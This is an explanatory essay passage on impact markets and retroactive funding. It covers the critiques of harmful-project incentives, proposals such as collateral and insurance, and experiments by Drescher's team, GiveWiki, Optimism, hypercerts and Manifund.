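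A second problem remains even if most funders are careful, because a certificate's price depends on the highest bid any future funder will make. Ofer had calculated in a comment on the original essay that the price of a harmful project's certificate falls to a tenth only if investors see less than a 10% chance that at least one relevant funder will judge the project favourably. That is hard with many funders. If twenty funders each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging the project, the chance that at least one does is 64%, and the certificate in Ofer's example is still worth about $64,000.

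Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one enthusiastic funder, but that funder has to believe in the project. On an impact market, investors may finance a project that they all expect to do harm, because they are betting on the small chance that it turns out well.

The team answered that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already offer a reward for anything, and that few investors would put serious money into a project no major funder wanted. Drescher had explained the second point in more detail in the comments under the essay: an investor might wait 5 or 20 years for a careless funder to appear while giving up returns of 10–30% a year elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt that investors would pursue modest, distant rewards. To match a 30% annual return, an investor would need almost 14 times the original stake after ten years, even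 if the sale were certain. The argument is weaker when the possible reward is enormous. Ofer gave the example of OpenAI. If investors saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion plus interest for its certificates, they would value them at $100 million today, even if everyone currently thought that founding the company had been a mistake.

The existence of other rewards doesn't show that a new market is harmless either. Drescher compared the team to someone opening a bazaar who worries about stolen goods. In this analogy, thieves will find it easier to sell elsewhere if the bazaar has enough security, and it will no longer add to theft. Ofer objected that the people at risk of funding harmful projects are ordinary issuers, investors and funders rather than a separate group of thieves, and that most of them would never deal in retroactive funding if nobody built a market for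 it. A successful market might also inspire less careful competitors.

Investors can also count on hindsight bias, because a funder who knows that a dangerous project turned out well will tend to overestimate how good it looked at the start. The team replied that long-running prize contests have the same problem and don't routinely cause catastrophes. Ofer had already answered this in the discussion of the contest, pointing out that earlier forum prizes judged posts soon after publication, when their ex ante and ex post values were still nearly the same. Impact markets would wait longer, and Drescher thought a year or two was realistic. (Drescher gave that figure in an imaginary debate with Ofer, who did not endorse the lines written for "Imagined Ofer".) Trammell's prediction markets addressed hindsight bias directly, but the team's answer relied on its willingness to remove risky certificates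 and limit resales.

The critics also worried about certificates that let owners change their plans. If a safe project is failing, its owners may try something dangerous in the hope of restoring the value of their shares. Drescher replied that a certificate covers only the actions it describes. If someone sells the impact of handing out leaflets and then blows up a slaughterhouse, they can't use the same certificate to get paid for the explosion. This limit works for a specific action like handing out leaflets, but a certificate for founding an organisation could cover almost anything the organisation later does.

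Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also applied their argument to the founders of impact markets. Founders could sell the impact of a market that succeeded but would owe nothing for one that did great harm, so they had a financial interest in decisions about whether to launch and whom to admit. The critics wanted donors to pay for founders' work only in advance, and retro funders to promise never to buy its impact. The team said that it wasn't motivated by money, would never enter its own contests, and was open to staying out of other people's. It opposed a general ban because it wanted to reward people who solved the market's safety problems. Drescher had argued in an earlier exchange that founders would gain nothing extra by building something harmful, since they would receive a windfall from any successful market, good or bad. That is true, but it also illustrates the conflict of interest, because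 the windfall gives them no reason to prefer a good market to a harmful one.

The team said its power to shut down the site gave it control over the market. It would finish the current contest but hold none in July, and it offered to put both critics on a curation committee. Ofer pointed out that operators would be reluctant to shut down a market if doing so could wipe out certificates that people had spent money and effort on. If users could export their records, another team might reopen the market. The critics had also asked that nobody launch a market without at least a weak consensus among effective altruists. The team answered that it had already launched one and didn't know how to measure such a consensus, but would welcome a way to do so before the next round.

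By April 2023, Drescher had conceded part of the argument in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*: people may not apply the norm reliably. An author might wrongly expect a reward for publishing dangerous information, or expect some later evaluator to pay for it. Evaluators might also make predictable mistakes, particularly about projects that could have either saved lives or destroyed civilisation and happened to go well. Drescher considered such disasters highly unlikely and was confident that careful moderation could prevent them on the team's own platform, though not on anyone else's.

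### Making investors pay for harm

Several readers of the critique proposed correcting the mismatch by giving investors something to lose. One suggested that participants deposit collateral, which a retro funder could destroy if the project did net harm. If Ofer's project had a 50% chance of causing harm, a $200,000 deposit would cost investors $100,000 on average, cancelling the certificate's whole expected value. If the chance of harm were only 1%, the deposit would have to be $10 million to have the same effect. Collateral is therefore more practical for common, moderate harms than for the rare catastrophes that worried the critics most. Drescher had already acknowledged in the essay that no realistic deposit could cover the end of civilisation.

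Somebody also has to set the size of the deposit before the project starts, which requires the forecasting that retro funders were supposed to leave to investors. Another reader therefore preferred insurance. Issuers would have to buy a policy that paid for whatever harm a trusted board later judged the project to have caused. Insurers would do the forecasting, and the board would only have to examine the occasional project that went wrong.

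The reader gives the example of Bob, whose project is equally likely to save one life or kill two people. If funders pay $1 million for a life saved and the board charges $1 million for each death, Bob can expect $500,000 from selling the certificate, but the insurer can expect to pay out $1 million and will charge at least that much. Bob loses money on average, so he has a good reason not to start. The insurance deters him only if he must buy it before starting, because after a success there is no harm left to insure and the policy would cost almost nothing. The reader admitted that this was a lot to ask when few people expect to sell their impact. Otherwise, a central body would have to assess how risky every successful project looked before it began.

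Drescher liked the insurance proposal, partly because it would also give auditors a reason to be careful. The Forum version includes a variant in which insurers pay a fine for a project that was harmful ex ante, and a larger fine if it predictably backfires. Drescher saw that insurers would have to trust whoever judged the projects, but had no solution.

Short selling, which Drescher's essay also considers, is a weaker remedy. A short seller borrows a certificate, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. Ofer devised the $1 million example to show why this fails. Someone who sells the certificate short at $80,000 has a 90% chance of keeping the money and a 10% chance of losing $920,000, for an average loss of $20,000. Short sellers can expect to profit when a certificate costs more than the average amount retro funders would pay for it, regardless of how much harm the project does. They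 could still help by publishing evidence that persuades funders not to buy. But Ofer doubted that people would criticise one another's work so openly, and warned that the publicity could draw attention to dangerous research.

Other readers questioned whether investors should have to pay for harm at all. Shareholders in ordinary companies also lose no more than their investment, and societies accept this because it encourages people to try new things. One reader called it unfair to demand special safeguards from projects that are trying to do good. Cotton-Barratt replied that startups usually grow if their work is good and stop if it is bad, and that people they harm can sue. He worried more about activities that have lasting effects even if nobody repeats or expands them. Ofer added that an impact market could make some harmful work, such as publishing a list of the most dangerous virology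 experiments, profitable for the first time.

When a reader asked whether the harm would outweigh the benefits, Ofer imagined funders setting aside $10 million to buy certificates five years later. Some projects would get money because of the market, and others would miss out on grants the $10 million could have paid for. Investors would have chosen the first group for its chance of spectacular success, whereas the funders would have expected the second group to do good. Ofer tentatively concluded that this exchange would do harm, but the conclusion depends heavily on the belief that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. The argument is much weaker for work such as distributing bednets, and one reader suggested keeping impact markets but excluding projects that deal with existential risk.

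Cotton-Barratt was likewise more open to markets for work that people can repeat or expand, where they can learn from early results before doing much harm. But repeated work soon has a track record, and by Drescher's calculations investors have little to gain from projects that everyone already expects to succeed.

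## What was tried, by Drescher's team and by others

Drescher's team launched the first version of its platform in May 2022 and tested it with a prize contest for EA Forum posts. In their announcement, Drescher and Brooks said the team and other interested funders would spend about $10,000 on shares in the impact of posts from May and June. The team was receiving an investment recommended through a regranting programme at the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

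The contest had no investors. Under its rules, authors were not allowed to take money in advance or promise anyone a future profit, since either could break securities law. Authors wrote at their own expense and the team paid for the posts it liked, as in an ordinary prize contest.

The judges had planned to compare posts with the Utility Function Extractor, a tool for recording how many times more valuable one item is than another. Drescher stopped using it after noticing that the answers came from figures settled in advance, and typed those figures into a spreadsheet instead. The team converted the judges' averaged ratings into dollars by estimating the cost of finding and paying someone to write a post of similar quality. At those valuations, offers for 20% of each winning post used up roughly the whole budget. Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* lists nine winners, so a budget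 of $10,000 implies an average valuation of about $5,500 and an average offer of about $1,100.

Most of the authors accepted, and one negotiated a higher price. This surprised Drescher, because authors the team had approached earlier had such high expectations for their work that they were reluctant to sell at such prices. The team split the shares equally with Austin Chen of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. The team refused to reward one post that Drescher thought was slightly more likely to do harm than good.

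The main disappointment was that only three of the 20 valid entries were new, when the team had expected about 40% to be. The team was fairly sure that the contest had prompted those three. The rules partly explain the result, since entering an existing post took a minute or two, while writing a new one took a lot of work for a chance at a modest prize.

Drescher concluded that impact markets need early investment to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway, reasoning that people sell shares cheaply at the start only if they need the money. Such a sale is some evidence of need, but an issuer who would have gone ahead regardless might also sell early, either to be sure of some income if the project fails or because an optimistic investor offers more than the issuer thinks the shares are worth.

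### From certificates to donor scores

By April 2023 the team had dropped certificates. *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* gives three reasons. Without a strong prospect of being paid, issuers didn't want to define their plans, list their contributors and promise never to sell overlapping certificates. In the United States, only accredited investors, who are mostly wealthy people and institutions, could legally trade certificates, and the team couldn't match them with each other without coming under the rules for brokers. Working out a legal route there alone could easily have cost more than $100,000 and still failed.

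The third reason was a shortage of retro funders. After several months of approaching funders and speaking at conferences, the team had interested two, including Scott Alexander. Both then lost most of their funding because it was tied to the Future Fund. A commenter on the contest announcement had already identified the shortage of retro funders as the bottleneck, arguing that speculators would come only once it was clear that somebody would eventually buy the certificates.

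The team turned to a crowdsourced charity evaluator called AI Safety Impact Markets, which it renamed AI Safety GiveWiki in autumn 2023. The team kept the idea that people with a good record of picking projects should have more influence, but removed the trading. Donors who knew a field well would register their gifts to small projects, and donors without time for research could give to the same projects.

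The ranking worked in three steps:

1. Evaluators gave credits to projects according to what they had achieved.
2. Each donor received a share of a project's credits, which was larger if the donor had given early or given a lot. Adding up these shares across projects produced the donor's score.
3. Each project then received a support score based on the size and timing of its donations and the scores of the people who made them. The site recommended the projects with the most support.

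Impact Markets illustrated the second step with two imaginary projects. Alex gives to Antiviral Algae on the first day, Avery on the second and Ash, who gives the most, on the third. Three other donors back Rainwater Refinement. The evaluators award the algae project 200 points and the water project 100, so Ash comes first in the donor ranking and Alex second. As for timing, only the order of donations counts, so a gap of a year between two gifts has the same effect as a gap of a day.

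Users couldn't profit by trading, because the site didn't allow trade in anything that could be turned into dollars. A donor at the top of the ranking might win a prize, either in cash or as a budget to give away, if a funder offered one. Otherwise the reward was influence over other people's donations. In October 2023, GiveWiki reported that about 50 donors with a combined budget of $614,401 wanted to use its recommendations, but that a person who registered their donations would probably move less than 10% of that sum. The budgets were what donors said they could give, so they don't show how much money the site moved.

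That autumn's evaluation showed how much work the first step required. According to GiveWiki's *The top AI safety bets for 2023*, the team recruited ten outside evaluators, some of whom turned out not to have time. The team wanted them to score individual papers, events and videos as well as whole projects. Only two of the individual outputs got more than two evaluations, so the team set those scores aside and relied on the credits for whole projects.

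The final recommendations could differ a good deal from the evaluators' ranking. AI Safety Events came second in credits but missed the list of top recommendations because too few of its donors had registered their gifts. The Simon Institute, which works on governance, came ninth in credits but tied for first in support. The system was meant to let donors' records outweigh a single evaluation, but this made the ranking depend on which donors had entered their data.

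It also depended heavily on large funders. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same users, Drescher reported that the top three donors in the full ranking were the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the defunct Future Fund, whose public grants Drescher had imported. GiveWiki was supposed to find small projects that such funders overlook, but if their grants carried the most weight, the site would partly reproduce their choices. The team had recognised that one large early donation might dominate the ranking for years, and was trying out scores that ignored the size of gifts or counted only those from the past year.

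### Impact credits

Drescher still hoped to bring back profit-seeking investors, but by having them trade a standard unit instead of certificates for single projects. Drescher (2023) called this unit an impact credit in *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* and modeled it on carbon credits. Evaluators would award credits to investors whose projects had succeeded. Governments and foundations would place standing offers to buy credits at a price they chose, and investors could sell to them.

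One advantage of credits is that buyers and sellers of every project would trade in the same market, instead of each certificate having only a few buyers of its own. Drescher also hoped that credits would legally count as a commodity, like gold or carbon credits, so that issuers wouldn't have to register each project with the US securities regulator. Charities would still sell certificates, but whole, perhaps one for each blog post or paper.

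GiveWiki's scores were the first of three planned phases. Once the site had more than about 100 active users a month, the team planned to introduce credits as play money and let the best donors do some of the evaluating. Trading credits for dollars would come last, after the team had raised money for the legal work.

Carbon credits have a common unit, a tonne of carbon dioxide, but for impact credits, evaluators would have to put very different effects on one scale. When a reader asked in 2024 what "impact" meant, Drescher gave the example of protecting a forest from logging. The forest absorbs carbon dioxide, but loggers may cut down another forest instead and have to travel further to work. More wild animals will be born, and many will die of hunger or disease. Credits would shift the hardest part of the job, weighing all these effects, from buyers to evaluators, and GiveWiki had already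 struggled to find enough evaluators for AI safety alone.

The survey also suggested who might pay for checking claims, which *Toward Impact Markets* had left open. Drescher's company would set standards and charge buyers for accounts, projects for registration and verification, and other auditors for accreditation. These fees would fund the checking, but the company would also be checking projects whose business it had a reason to keep.

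The credits never reached that stage. Drescher reported in *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (December 2023) that the site was combining the donations of 220 donors to 88 projects. This is the last post about GiveWiki on Drescher's forum page, and later posts cover subjects such as mental health chatbots and animal welfare. Drescher's 2026 profile lists the charity evaluator among past work, but it also names retroactive funding as one of the ways Drescher would like to support AI safety and cooperation between countries.

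### Optimism and hypercerts

Other groups were running larger experiments. Drescher's team spoke at Funding the Commons, a conference run by the technology company Protocol Labs. After the June 2022 critique, Impact Markets promised to contact Protocol Labs, Optimism and the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin about the risks. In a 2023 survey, Drescher compared the team's project with Optimism's programme, hypercerts and Manifund, which had all developed separately.

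| | Who judges | Who pays for results | Can investors enter? | Can owners resell claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum contest | Drescher's team | The team and Manifold Markets | No | Yes, but the buyers had no plans to |
| GiveWiki | Recruited evaluators | Any funder who offers a prize | Only as donors | No |
| Optimism's RetroPGF | Voters chosen for the programme | Optimism | No | No |
| Hypercerts | Evaluators chosen by users | Any willing funder | Yes | Yes |
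| Manifund | Five judges in 2023, interested funders in 2024 | Sponsors and philanthropic funders | Yes, but for charitable returns only in 2024 | Yes |

Optimism's RetroPGF is by far the largest of these and has the simplest design. It rewards people whose work has already helped Optimism's blockchain ecosystem. The first round, in 2021, split $1 million among 58 projects. The second, in 2023, gave 10 million of Optimism's tokens to 195 projects, and the third, which ended in early 2024, gave 30 million tokens to 501.

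The voting method changed as the programme grew. In the first round, voters used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same project uses more of a voter's credits than the last. In the third, each voter proposed an amount for any project they had assessed. A project with at least 17 votes qualified for a payment based on the median proposal, so a few enthusiasts couldn't push up its reward by proposing huge sums. But fewer than 150 voters had to assess several hundred projects, far more than anyone could study carefully. In the fourth round, Optimism asked voters to choose and weight measures of blockchain use instead of judging each project. Drescher had rejected fixed measures, but they are more practical on a blockchain, which records much of the relevant activity automatically.

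Drescher found in 2023 that RetroPGF was rewarding people without the tradable tokens of the 2021 proposal. The programme is good evidence that a funder can pay large sums for finished work over several rounds, but it can't show whether investors would find better projects than grantmakers, because no investors took part.

David Dalrymple invented hypercerts, which address the problem of defining a claim by describing work and its impact in a standard form. The form records what people did, when they did it and who contributed, so that contributors can be the first owners. It also records the claimed outcomes and the owner's rights, which may include a claim on future retroactive funding or be limited to displaying the hypercert publicly.

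Hypercerts separate recording the work from judging or funding it. Anyone can create a hypercert, other people can add evaluations, and a funder can decide whether and how to pay. If everyone uses the same form, buyers can compare claims from different markets and spot some duplicates. This could help the auditors in Drescher's original plan, although someone still has to check that the claims are true.

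The separation also leaves it to evaluators and funders to avoid rewarding harmful projects. An issuer can specify which outcomes a hypercert covers, and might leave out the bad ones. The hypercerts team assured Drescher that evaluators would be expected to consider every outcome anyway. The paper proposing hypercerts also warns against retrospective funding for work that could do serious harm.

In 2023 there were tens of thousands of hypercerts, and about 20,000 blockchain addresses were using them, so many people were evidently willing to try them. But a hypercert can exist without an early investor or any later payment, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the market would work.

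### Manifund's trials with investors

Manifund came closest to testing the whole cycle. It grew out of a charity, supported with $500,000 from the Future Fund, that let Manifold Markets users donate their winnings. According to *What happened to impact markets*, two people built the first version of Manifund's site in less than two weeks for a funding round that Scott Alexander wanted to run.

The round began in March 2023 and was limited to projects about forecasting. Alexander's blog and Manifold Markets promised at least $20,000 in retroactive grants, and profit-seeking investors paid for 18 projects they thought judges might value. Six months later, five judges, including Alexander, assessed the projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that some had collapsed and their investors had lost all the money they put in, while others were worth far more than investors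 had predicted.

Here investors did choose the projects and bear the losses. But nobody asked a grantmaker to choose from the same proposals at the start, so the round can't show whether investors chose better. Large gains don't show this either. They mean that the early prices of some projects were far too low, and with only 18 projects, a few lucky choices could account for much of the profit.

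Six months was also a short time to judge results. Judges were instructed to value an unfinished project by its current state and what that suggested about its future. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant gave a project a 5–10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. Another found that estimate easier to accept than a flat valuation of $50,000, which is what a 5% chance of $1 million is worth. But the second participant also noticed that most of this value still lay in the future, although the market was supposed to reward results. Retro funders who pay this early have to guess at future results, much as ordinary grantmakers do.

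Manifund concluded from the trial that it should evaluate projects more often and let people who weren't accredited investors trade with charitable money. It took that approach in a market for the 2024 round of ACX Grants, Alexander's grant programme. Four philanthropic funders expressed interest in buying results. Manifund explained that someone who invested $100 in a project that doubled in value would have $200 to give to any charity, but couldn't withdraw the money.

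This let ordinary donors take part, but it gave up the private capital that Drescher's team had described as a big source of the market's benefits, because people who want a personal profit have no reason to invest. Donors still take a risk, since a bad choice leaves them with less to give away. This makes the ACX market a test of how well donors choose, much like GiveWiki, but with a clearer penalty for mistakes.

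By then Manifund was spending most of its time on other things. After the forecasting investors had made their choices, the organisers had nothing to do on the market for six months. In that time Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested that they organise regranting, in which a donor gives trusted people budgets to distribute. A donor backed the idea, and Manifund later built a general platform for public grant applications.

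Its retrospective attributes the small trials' disappointing results to the effort of coordinating everyone and a shortage of people who can judge early projects as an investor would. The author had recently offered a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers, but nobody signed up. The author still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy at a large scale, and hopes AI will make unusual assets easier to price, but says in the comments on the EA Forum copy that impact markets are not Manifund's immediate priority.

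Manifund now suggests that many founders should set up ordinary companies instead of charities. Small funders could buy shares at the start, and a large funder could later pay the company a prize for good work, or invest at a higher valuation and give earlier shareholders a chance to sell. Company law already settles many of the ownership questions that certificates raise. But a share covers everything the company will ever do, which is why Drescher had advised against certificates for whole organisations. The distribution mismatch would also remain.

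For existing charities, Manifund plans demonstrations with imaginary money. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Manifund asks what would have happened if Timaeus, an AI safety research group, had sold shares when it raised $599,700 in 2023. By 2026 Resolution, a newer organisation with several founders from Timaeus, had $160 million in funding. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, 53 times what Timaeus had raised. The $143,000 Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus would then have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the regranting programme had spent in total.

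No retro funder has offered to pay that price, and the calculation uses money raised as a stand-in for good done. It also starts from a grant already known to have led to something big, and the result depends heavily on how much credit Timaeus gets. If Timaeus got 10% of the credit instead of 20%, the imaginary stake would be worth about $3.8 million and would no longer cover the cost of the programme.
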